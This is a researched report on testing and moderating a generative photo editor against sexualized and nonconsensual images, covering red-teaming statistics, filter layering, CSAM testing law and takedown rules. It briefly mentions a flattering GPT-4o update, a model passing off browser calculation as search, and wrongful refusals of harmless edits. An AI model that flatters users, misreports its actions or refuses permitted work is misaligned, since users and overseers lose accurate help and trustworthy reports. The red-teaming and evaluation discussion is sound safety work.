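Randomly sampling real requests is a poor way to find a rare failure whose cause somebody can guess. Suppose the photo editor always fails when a user uploads a swimsuit picture alongside a friend's portrait, and one request in a million does this. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 0.3% chance of including one. A tester who thinks of trying this combination, as users of Grok did, finds the failure on the first try.

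Red-teaming can show that a tool is able to produce a bad picture, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". One such picture is enough, whatever the sample size, and the team can fix the cause without knowing how often the problem would have come up.

Targeting can also tighten the statistical bound. If 1% of requests involve undressing or posing someone, and every sexualized edit comes from that 1%, the team can run all 3,000 tests on those requests. If no test fails, the bound is 0.1% of 50,000 daily requests, or 50 failures a day instead of 5,000. Showing that the feature meets the target of 10 a day takes 15,000 tests instead of 1.5 million. But the team must know how large the risky group is and be right that no sexualized edits come from outside it.

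A more ambitious approach extracts more information from each prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a text model was to give a dangerous answer to each query, even when its usual answer was a refusal. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above a given level falls roughly in a straight line as the level rises. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the highest scores in a much larger set of queries.

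Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to estimate the risk in 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but an error of that size could mean 100 failures a day instead of 10. The method also assumes that the larger set contains the same kinds of queries as the smaller one. A new trick that spreads among users after launch would break that assumption.

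### Would another team get the same result?

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much red-teaming results depend on the instructions that red-teamers receive. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and took the instruction sheets from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They rewrote each sheet for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same automated attacker followed each version against five text models, making 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

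Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model. Switching the harm typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, and switching the model typically changed them by a factor of 1.31.

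The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than they look, because the sheets that included them also differed in other ways. The experiment also used a program instead of human teams, who might vary more or less. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without seeing the instructions behind it. They are right about percentages, although a forbidden picture is forbidden whatever the testers were told.

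The same test can give different results each time it is run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs of AI security testers against one target known to be vulnerable. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in fully in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, so a single GPT-4o-mini run had a 44% chance of falling short of a full break-in. GPT-4o-mini also took 98 different routes in 100 runs, so running the weaker attacker repeatedly could reveal more holes than relying on the stronger one.

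Results also depend on the type of test. In its pilot, NIST scored each chatbot separately with fixed prompts, red-teamers, and ordinary people doing everyday tasks. On a scale where 10 is worst, a meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts, 3.39 with red-teamers and 2.80 with ordinary users. A chatbot meant to discuss television without spoilers scored 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29 on the same three tests. A company that ran only the fixed prompts would have overestimated the problems ordinary users had with the meal planner and underestimated those they had with the television chatbot.

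Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often a new model would fail after launch. They took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the newer model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the failures, and they compared that count with the rate after launch. Their data covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Where the real rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts were right in 7 of 13, which is close to chance.

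Predicting the size of the change was harder. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming it would fail as often as its predecessor. The researchers froze the forecasts after the model's release but before seeing the real rates. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product.

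The photo editor's team could use the idea, but not straight away. The study left out conversations with file attachments, so it didn't test photo uploads. A company launching a feature for the first time also has no earlier requests to replay.

### China's 90% pass rate

China has set numerical criteria for safety testing in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025). It took effect on November 1, 2025, and builds on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), technical document TC260-003. The agency classes the standard as recommended, but it is also meant to support the official registration of AI services.

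The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, defamation and unauthorized use of someone's likeness. Providers must have three question banks and update them at least monthly.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content risks | 2,000, with 50 for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of outputs free of all 31 risks |
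| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A provider that scores exactly 90% on a sample of 1,000 outputs has 100 unsafe ones. If the questions are a random sample of all such questions, the 95% range for the true pass rate runs from about 88% to 92%. A model with a true rate of 89%, which should fail, would still pass a single sample about one time in six. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, the provider would need roughly 916 clean outputs rather than 900.

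The average can also hide a complete failure on one risk. Take a bank of the minimum size with 20 questions about the use of someone's likeness. A random sample of half the bank would include about ten of them. A model could fail all ten and lose only one percentage point, which is bad news for anyone relying on the standard to judge a photo editor. Even ten clean results out of ten would leave room for a failure rate of 26% on such questions. (The rule of three is too rough for so small a sample, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

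The test questions concentrate on risky subjects, so a 90% pass rate doesn't mean that one ordinary request in ten goes wrong. The rate also applies to the model's output before any filtering, so the finished service may do much better. The standard is best understood as a minimum for the model, though it is demanding in some ways. It requires a test for excessive refusals, including on questions about China's political system, history and beliefs, and calls for a new assessment after every important update.

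### What a staged release adds

A staged release lets a team test a feature on real requests instead of imagined ones. If the photo editor would get 5 million requests a day at full scale, releasing it to a random 1% of users should bring in about 50,000 a day. After 30 days, the team would have about 1.5 million requests, a number it could not have tested in advance.

The small scale also limits the damage. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the feature produces about 50 forbidden pictures a day instead of 5,000, and the first should appear within about half an hour. The team still has to notice the failures, and complaints alone are a poor count of them, so it also needs to check a random sample of the finished pictures. Official guidance on drug safety likewise advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

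Before the release starts, the team should write down what result will stop it. An editor whose true rate is exactly at the limit of two failures per million would produce three on average over the 30 days, with a 95% chance of at least one. Stopping at the first confirmed failure would therefore nearly always halt this editor, even though it meets the team's target. That may be the right choice if the failure is a fake nude. For a less serious fault, the team might stop at the eighth failure, which an editor at the limit would reach only about 1% of the time, while one with ten times that failure rate would reach it in about eight days. Fixing the rule and the length of the trial in advance also keeps managers from widening access after one lucky week or extending a bad trial until the average improves.

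Automatic stops limit harm without preventing it. *FIRE* (2026) describes live software experiments protected by isolation, a cap on how much of the system an experiment could reach, and monitors that ended an experiment after a violation. Faults kept occurring during the 81 days after all three protections were in place, but the researchers recorded no resulting burden on the system. That is a good outcome for servers, but in the photo editor, such a monitor would act only after someone had made the picture, and perhaps after her classmates had seen it.

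Testing can still miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million requests has only a 14% chance of appearing in a test of 1.5 million, but at full scale it would happen about every two days. Failure rates also change after launch. For the typical category that Williams and colleagues tracked, the failure rate varied more during the life of one model than between successive models.

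Some harms take longer to appear than most trials last. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious side effects to ask how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A teenager who asks for a thinner version of herself every evening may seem fine after two weeks. These harms can also look like success, because someone who depends on a chatbot uses it more. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, although the update had passed the company's tests.

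A small trial does much less to protect people who don't use the feature. With the original photo editor, a trial limited to 1% of users could still have let them alter pictures of anyone on the network. The person pictured might not have access to the tool or ever see the result, and so would never complain, while the user who requested the edit might rate the feature highly. To count those harms, the team has to survey a sample of the people pictured.

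## How can a company test for material that is illegal to create?

The photo editor's team can recruit adult volunteers and try thousands of times to make the tool sexualize their pictures. It can't do the same with pictures of children, because if the tool complies, the company has an illegal image on its servers and the person who typed the request may have committed a crime. If the tool refuses, the team learns only that one attempt failed.

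OpenAI measured Sora 2's filters using a version of the generator that never refuses. A company can't use this method for CSAM either, because it would be producing the material in bulk.

### US federal law

AI-generated CSAM is generally illegal, and *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that no federal protection covers companies or researchers who test whether a model can make it.

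The exceptions come from the constitutional right to free speech. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual material that involved no real child. Congress then wrote a narrower law, Section 1466A, which also covers computer-generated images. According to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, that law survives because it covers only obscene material, which the right to free speech generally doesn't protect. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concluded that some AI-made material is protected speech but faked pornographic images of teenage girls are not.

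A federal appeals court has since upheld the dismissal of a charge against a man named Anderegg for possessing obscene virtual images at home. The ruling, summarized by Law.co, follows an older Supreme Court decision protecting private possession of obscene material in the home. It is little help to a company, because a test lab isn't a home and the dismissed charge was for possession, not for making or distributing images. Testers also can't be sure beforehand whether a picture will resemble a real child.

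Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders accept no such limits. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, said Thorn would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky.

Some states, including Arkansas, exempt this kind of testing from their own laws, but a state exemption doesn't protect testers from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor, a rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet set conditions. The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, though a later administration could withdraw it. The department did something similar in 2022 for security researchers who might otherwise have faced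 charges under the federal hacking law.

In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualized images of real people on X, Pfefferkorn was still asking Congress to hold hearings and start work on a safe harbor, according to Newser's summary of her argument in the *New York Times*.

### The UK's testing defense

Britain has gone further and passed legislation on such testing. In November 2025 a Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted for creating illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government proposed a defense for authorized testers, which became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

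These sections let the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, create the defense through regulations. The defense can cover tests of whether a technology can produce prohibited material, and investigations of whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. Besides CSAM, the listed offenses cover extreme pornography and the creation of fake intimate images of adults. The photo editor's team could therefore also need authorization for some tests involving adults who hadn't consented.

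The Act doesn't specify who may become a tester. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds CSAM online and gets it removed. Government staff could also qualify, according to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025).

Testers would have to meet conditions set in the regulations or by the minister, who could suspend or withdraw an authorization. Breaking these conditions could become an offense punishable by a fine, and testers might have to pay fees to cover supervision. The government also promised a group of experts to help design both safeguards against leaks and support for the people doing the testing. Parliament must approve the regulations but does not vote on individual authorizations. The government says this is because it may need to add or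 change testers quickly.

The two sections took effect on June 29, 2026, but they only let the minister make regulations. A company can't rely on the defense until those regulations exist and the minister has authorized it. The government doesn't appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026.

### "Without right" in EU law

The EU's new prohibition on AI systems that generate CSAM applies to conduct "without right". The same words appear in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. According to its preamble, they let member states allow a defense for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose, and they also allow authorities to investigate crimes.

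If the phrase means the same in the new prohibition, a test that national law permits would fall outside the ban. But the phrase doesn't authorize anyone to test, so a company would still need a defense in the criminal law of each country where it works, which could be difficult to find. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold, 2026) examines German law and warns that providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk, even when users make the images.

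### What companies can test lawfully

Companies mostly rely on substitutes for illegal material. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, recommends testing with lawful content and scenarios in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). The group acknowledges that legal limits reduce what such tests can reveal.

A company can start by comparing the pictures it plans to use as training data with the shared fingerprints of known CSAM and removing any matches. This is worthwhile in itself because it prevents the model from learning from those victims' pictures. It won't catch abuse images that nobody has identified, and it can't show that the finished model is unable to make new ones.

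A model may be able to combine things it learned separately from lawful pictures. Companies can try to prevent this by keeping sexual content and images of children apart in training, for example by removing one of the two. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from tests that used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Even after automatically filtering out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, her team could still get the model to produce the combination.

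That result shows that imperfect filtering can leave an ability in place, but not what perfect filtering would do. If a dataset had 10 million pictures of children, 6% would still be 600,000. Separation is probably also less effective for a photo-editing tool than for one that generates images from text alone, because the user's photo can supply what the training data left out. A model trained without pictures of children would also be bad at restoring family portraits.

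Testers can also check the two abilities separately, by asking for ordinary pictures of children in one test and nude adults in another. Thorn considers a model that can make both capable of making sexual images of children. This test gives a sensible warning without creating an illegal image, but it doesn't show how often the finished product would fail. Even thousands of hostile requests for nude adults without a failure would set an upper limit only on the failure rate for adults. The rate for children may well be lower, because companies have good reason to make those safeguards stricter, but a lawful test can't confirm it.

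Where the prompts themselves are legal, a company can send them to its prompt filter with the generator disconnected. This tests only the prompt filter, which may not be the most effective layer of protection. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, which covered other kinds of forbidden content, checking prompts would have caught fewer forbidden images than checking the finished images.

To test the check on finished pictures, a company needs help from an organization that may lawfully hold CSAM. According to Mithani, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is the only one with federal authorization in the United States. The company supplies its classifier, and the organization runs it on real material and returns the results without showing the company any pictures. Rust-Smith said that when one of Thorn's models performs poorly, the engineers have to wait for feedback from such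 partners, which slows their work.

This method measures what share of known images a classifier recognizes, but not how well the classifier would recognize new AI-made images, which may look different, or how often the generator would make them.

Even a lawful test can accidentally produce an illegal picture. The Tech Coalition advises companies to decide in advance how they will respond, since they must report such material to the national center or the relevant authority. It has created a standard form for these reports that marks the picture as a test result, so that investigators don't spend time looking for a suspect or victim who may not exist.

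### Safety by Design

In 2024 several companies, including Civitai, Meta and Microsoft, committed to Thorn's Safety by Design principles for building, releasing and maintaining generative models. The principles include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Thorn rated this testing among the most significant steps a developer could take, but US law makes it risky to do fully.

Mithani found that few companies discuss this work in public, possibly because they fear the legal consequences. Anthropic wrote in a post about its commitment that it was working on red-teaming for such material, but didn't describe its approach. A spokesperson later told Mithani that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation and continue to assess what the models can do. That statement is some evidence of effort, but an outsider can't learn from it what the experts tried, what they found or whether they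 relied entirely on substitutes.

Companies have an understandable reason to withhold their numbers. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts (a 50% failure rate) than in 10 million (0.005%), but both could produce the same headline. A company that tests harder may also find more failures and look worse than one that barely tests. These are good reasons to publish the number of attempts and the method along with the failures, but not to publish nothing. A company could report how many lawful substitute tests it ran, and what it changed as a result, without giving offenders a list of prompts.

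### Should testers get an exemption?

The main argument for an exemption is that offenders are already running these tests. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that the IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Without an exemption, a company that learns of a new way around its filters can change them but can't directly test whether the change worked.

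An exemption for companies would address only part of the problem. According to Mithani, many of these images come from open-source models that had real abuse images in their training data. Anyone can run such a model on their own computer, so a safer photo editor on a social network won't prevent those images from being made.

The most obvious danger is that an offender could pose as a tester. Pfefferkorn would protect only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. In Britain, the government would approve testers and set the conditions for their work. Either approach is much safer than a general exception for anyone who claims good intentions. But Pfefferkorn's rule could exclude independent researchers, who might look for failures that a company would rather not find, and government approval could be slow for a small developer.

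A deeper objection is that the test itself does harm. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, write that CSAM does harm as soon as it exists, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. On that view, deleting a test picture immediately doesn't undo the harm. Supporters of testing can reply that a few pictures made under supervision may prevent many more. That reply is strongest when the picture resembles no real child and weakest when the model has trained on images of actual victims. An exemption could reflect this by forbidding testers to upload photos of real children and requiring them to remove images of victims from the training data first.

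Testing can also harm testers, who may have to look at the results. Software could grade most of the pictures without displaying them, and testers could stop after the first confirmed failure. These measures would reduce exposure but not eliminate it, because a person still has to check some of the software's grades. That person needs training, limits on exposure and the right to refuse the work, so the British plan for expert advice on testers' welfare is important.

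Some critics doubt that an exemption would change much. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change, but doubts that xAI, the company behind Grok, has much interest in making its model safer. Baroness Kidron called the British defense "permission, not obligation" in a speech reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*. She proposed an amendment that would have made risk assessment mandatory and required companies to address the risks within 14 days. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the IWF, which says it is ready to test models itself, also calls for mandatory testing before release.

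Legal permission to test won't by itself persuade a company that doesn't want to know what its model can produce. But a duty to test directly for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can only work once testers have legal protection. Until then, a government could require lawful substitutes for direct testing, and a company that skipped those could hardly blame the criminal law for its failure to test.

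## Which safeguards work while a generative feature is live?

Once the photo editor is live, users will send requests that no tester tried, and the company has only seconds to deal with each one. It relies on several safeguards. Some act before the picture exists, and others only after people have seen it. The better safeguards stop most openly forbidden requests, but they do much worse when the harm isn't obvious from the wording, and they block a surprising number of harmless requests.

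### What each layer is for

The check on the prompt catches users who openly ask for something forbidden. It takes little computation because it runs before anything is generated, but it examines only the words. The check on the uploaded photo is meant to catch requests that are dangerous because of what the picture shows. In the photo editor, it also has to establish whether the people shown have agreed to the edit.

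If a request passes both checks, the model may still refuse it. The model can use the whole conversation as context, which helps with cases that blocklists don't cover, but it may answer the same request differently on another try. A classifier then inspects the finished picture. It can catch a bad result from an innocent request, such as a beach edit in which the generator removed too much clothing.

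Matching uploads against fingerprints of known illegal images can stop people from using known abuse images as source material and from reposting pictures that moderators have removed. It does not detect newly generated pictures.

Account limits make it harder for users to succeed by repeating a request. If an account gets only 20 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has an 18% chance of working at least once. Age limits keep children away from a feature or its riskier settings, but only as well as the company knows its users' ages.

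Some harmful pictures will get past these safeguards, but limiting their spread reduces how many people see them. The company can hold a user's edited picture of someone else until that person approves it, or keep AI-made posts out of recommendations. User reports catch harms that depend on context. For example, only the woman in a picture may know that an ordinary street scene shows her outside the home of a man she has fled. Kelley and colleagues note that hate and harassment take too many forms for fingerprints alone, so platforms mostly use their own classifiers and user reports. Human reviewers settle disputed cases and correct the software.

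### How one filter performs at scale

Suppose the editor receives 5 million requests a day and 0.2% of them break the rules. A filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of lawful requests.

| | Forbidden requests | Lawful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,000 | 4,990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,500 | 49,900 |
| Let through | 500 | 4,940,100 |

The filter blocks 59,400 requests a day, but only 16% of them break the rules. This can happen even with a good filter, because requests that follow the rules outnumber those that break them by 499 to 1.

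A single block is therefore weak evidence that a user did anything wrong. Several blocks are better evidence, but a swimwear designer may trigger the same mistaken block every day. People also cannot check every block. At a minute each, that would take 990 hours a day, or about 124 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

Catching 99% of forbidden requests instead of 95% would cut the number missed from 500 to 100, but it would raise the share of blocks that are correct only to 17%. Reducing wrongful blocks from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 66%. The company could get much the same result by applying the filter only to the 10% of requests that change someone's body or clothes, if all the forbidden requests are in that group.

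### When a second layer helps

"Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth," *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes. The value of a second layer depends on how well it handles the cases that the first one missed. The share of forbidden requests that gets past both is

m₁ × m₂

where m₁ is the share that the first filter misses and m₂ is the share of those misses that the second filter also misses. If the two fail independently, m₂ is simply the second filter's ordinary miss rate. Two filters that each miss 5% would then let through 0.25% of forbidden requests, or 25 a day instead of 500. But if the second filter misses 60% of what the first one missed, 300 a day get through.

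*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much the benefit of combining safeguards depends on the assumption that they fail independently. If ten protections each failed one time in ten, and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in 10 billion cases.

A second filter also blocks some lawful requests by mistake. If it blocks 1% of the lawful requests that the first filter let through, the total number wrongly blocked nearly doubles, to about 99,300 a day. Independent filters therefore catch more abuse but also block more lawful requests.

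OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 shows roughly how independent its two checks are. The check on prompts caught 77% of all forbidden pictures, but only 69% of those that the check on finished pictures had missed. If the checks were independent, about 20 forbidden pictures would have got through both, but 27 did. The difference is fairly small, probably because one check works on words and the other on images.

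Two filters built on similar models may make more of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. The study didn't test moderation, but its results are a good reason to check how a second filter handles the first one's failures before paying for it.

### What recent tests found

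*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image editors consider the photo as well as the instruction. The study paired 660 photos, half of them unsafe, with nine general instructions. Some were harmful, some were neutral (such as improving the quality), and some were requests to hide sensitive details. The table shows how often two of the systems refused.

| Request | Gemini | GPT |
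|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any photo | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral edit, unsafe photo | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Hiding sensitive details, unsafe photo | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Harmless edit, safe photo on a risky theme | 10.9% | 7.0% |
| Harmless edit, ordinary photo | 3.6% | 0.7% |

The refusals in the second row aren't always right, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because a news editor may have good reason to brighten a war photograph. Those in the third row are harder to defend, because requests to blur a victim's face were refused about as often as requests to sharpen the picture.

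Sexual content was the main exception to this weakness with photos. GPT allowed 14.8% of sexual requests with unsafe photos, compared with 60.4% of those with safe photos. For hate, whether the photo was safe made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues think sexual content is the exception because nudity detectors are mature, as companies have used them for over a decade. If so, checks for other harms could improve too.

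The study tested older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 mini, and counted refusals without judging the finished pictures. Still, the last row suggests that the 1% in the example above is realistic. At 5 million requests a day, GPT's 0.7% would mean about 35,000 wrongful refusals and Gemini's 3.6% about 180,000. *OVERT* (2025) also found that wrongful refusals were widespread among text-to-image tools. Rewriting the prompts often reduced refusals, but the pictures matched the original request less well.

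Safeguards are especially bad at blocking pictures that look harmless but serve a harmful purpose, such as forged records or posters giving dangerous medical advice. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image generators with 669 requests for such pictures. On average the generators refused 2.45% of the requests, and the strictest refused 5.38%.

The researchers then tested several safety detectors on 500 of the harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of the same types. Five publicly available dedicated detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful pictures. One of them, Llama Guard 4, caught 14.6% when it had only the picture and 43% when it also had the prompt. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer specific questions about what each picture could help someone do, which caught 90.8% of the harmful pictures and flagged none of the harmless ones. With only 200 harmless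 pictures tested, the wrongful-block rate could still be 1.5% by the rule of three, or about 75,000 pictures a day, so a company would need a larger test before using this method.

The choice of classifier also matters for more familiar harms. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human judgments of 400 generated pictures. The classifiers agreed with the human judgments 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time.

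### Outside English

A text filter can do well in English but poorly in other languages because its developers never trained it on difficult cases in those languages, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes one such filter. It can also treat a harmless message as riskier just because it isn't in the Latin alphabet. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tested filters for African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English.

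English isn't always the safest language, though. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyzed 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 versions of commercial language models, and found that 22 versions were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. A company therefore can't assume that its model is safer in either.

How well a filter works depends on culture as well as language. For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South submitted generated pictures that they considered harmful, and the image filter ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of them safe. This was partly because the filter looked only for violent, sexual and dangerous content, so a degrading stereotype could fall outside its categories. But it most often missed sexually explicit pictures, which its categories did cover.

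### Consent to use a likeness

A filter may detect that a picture shows a real woman, but it can't determine from the picture whether she agreed to it. The company needs a record of her consent and a rule for when there isn't one. An opt-in rule prohibits using her likeness until she agrees, while an opt-out rule, which Meta briefly applied to public Instagram profiles with Muse Image, lets people use it until she objects.

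The best argument for an opt-out rule is that most edits are trivial. Few people mind a friend adding a party hat to their picture, and a tool that needed permission from everyone in a group photo would be nearly useless for holiday pictures. But an opt-out rule relies on people to object to a feature they may never have heard of, and someone without an account has no setting to change.

Opting out is also hard to enforce. A setting on a person's account can block requests that tag them, but not requests that use a photo of them uploaded from somewhere else. To block those, the company would have to recognize the person's face, so they would have to give it biometric data to opt out.

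Making an account public lets strangers see its photos, but it doesn't mean the owner consents to their altering them. She may have chosen the setting years before such tools existed, and she can't consent for the friends and children in her pictures. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) covers ordinary social media photos, including non-intimate ones, that people in Britain repost with degrading comments or alter with AI.

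A company also has to verify that the person consenting is the person depicted. An uploaded photo is weak evidence of this, since a former partner may have hundreds of them. When OpenAI launched its Sora app in 2025, users who wanted to appear in videos first had to record themselves moving and speaking. Consent also needs limits on who may use the likeness and for what, because someone who agrees to appear in friends' birthday clips hasn't thereby agreed to appear in a political advertisement.

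Revoking consent should stop new pictures at once and let the person remove old ones from the service. It can't delete copies that others have downloaded, and the company should explain this before the person consents.

A strict opt-in rule for everyone would let a head of state veto satire. A more reasonable rule would require consent for any sexual picture and for realistic scenes that viewers could mistake for evidence, but not for obvious caricatures of public figures. Moderators would still have to decide which caricatures are obvious.

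### After a picture has spread

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them. The Act covers AI-made images as well as real ones. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that the person didn't consent, and contact details. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since May 19, 2026. Platforms that break it face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

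The Act covers social networks, messaging apps and gaming platforms, among others, but *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* notes that it excludes email and broadband providers. A platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies within the same 48 hours. The FTC advises platforms to give each request a tracking number and to accept requests from people without an account.

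The FTC sent reminders to large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, before the deadline, as ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports. The day after enforcement began, it announced warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, because they appeared to have no removal process. It also opened a complaint site, and FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to use it if 48 hours pass without a removal or a response. As of early December 2026, the FTC doesn't appear to have announced any lawsuit or fine under the Act. Investigations often take longer than half a year, so this is weak evidence about compliance.

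In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom has focused on stopping people from reposting these images. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services match uploads against a database at least as good as StopNCII, which holds fingerprints of intimate images. Victims create the fingerprints on their own devices, so they never have to hand over the images. The measure took effect on September 30, 2026. A service without matching must show that it has an equally effective alternative. Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their global revenue for breaking their legal duties (Ofcom, 2026).

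Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services by late October. Several were adopting StopNCII, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK. Ofcom had also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it declined to name. It planned to consult by the end of the year on changing its codes to reflect a new 48-hour removal requirement in UK law. In November, it announced stronger measures against CSAM in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

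The British regulator Ofcom's announcement, reposted by Wired-Gov, describes matching "the same or similar versions" of an image. This is broader than the US duty to find copies, which covers only known identical ones. Under the US rule, a victim might have to file a new request for a cropped copy.

Neither rule helps a victim who doesn't know a fake of her exists. A platform that owns the generator can do more by treating each confirmed report as a test failure as well as a removal request. Its staff can find which check failed to block the picture, fix that check, and look for other pictures that got through the same way.

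### Objections from free expression

Short deadlines can lead platforms to remove lawful images. Under the Take It Down Act, a single complaint showing that an image is still up after a valid request is enough to establish a violation, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Someone could exploit this to suppress a news photograph or a rival performer's consensual work, and the Act doesn't require platforms to let the person who posted it appeal.

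Supporters can reply that intimate images do much of their damage in the first hours. Nobody can recall a picture once thousands of people have saved it, whereas a platform can restore one it removed by mistake. This argument is convincing for a private person's nude picture but weaker for news photographs, which may no longer matter by the time they are restored. Platforms can reduce that risk by notifying whoever posted the image and reviewing disputed removals quickly, though the Act requires neither step.

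Shared databases could spread one mistake across many platforms. Ofcom's measure partly addresses this concern because the service is supposed to judge whether a matched image is illegal, but this protects lawful images only if someone does more than confirm the match.

Laws against the tools themselves may restrict too many lawful uses. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps but argues that Minnesota's ban, which xAI has sued to block, is so broad that it is unconstitutional. Supporters of such bans also have a strong argument, because removal rules help only after someone has made and shared a picture. A law aimed at sexual pictures made of identifiable people without their consent would prevent much of the harm and restrict fewer lawful uses.

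Blocking the 49,900 lawful requests each day in the example raises no such constitutional question, because a private company may choose what its product makes. But when a few companies run the most popular tools, their mistakes limit what many people can express. A company could tell users which rule blocked their request and let them ask for a human review. If people appealed 2% of all blocks, reviewers would get about 1,200 cases a day, or roughly 20 hours of work at one minute per case.

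## What does the law require before a feature goes live?

Whether the law requires any of this testing for the photo editor depends mostly on where its users live and how large the network is. A large social network must assess the risks before launching such a tool in the EU or the UK. The United States has no general rule requiring this, although a company that skips the testing may be held liable in court later.

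| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do before launch | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess any function likely to have a critical impact on risks | 6% of worldwide turnover |
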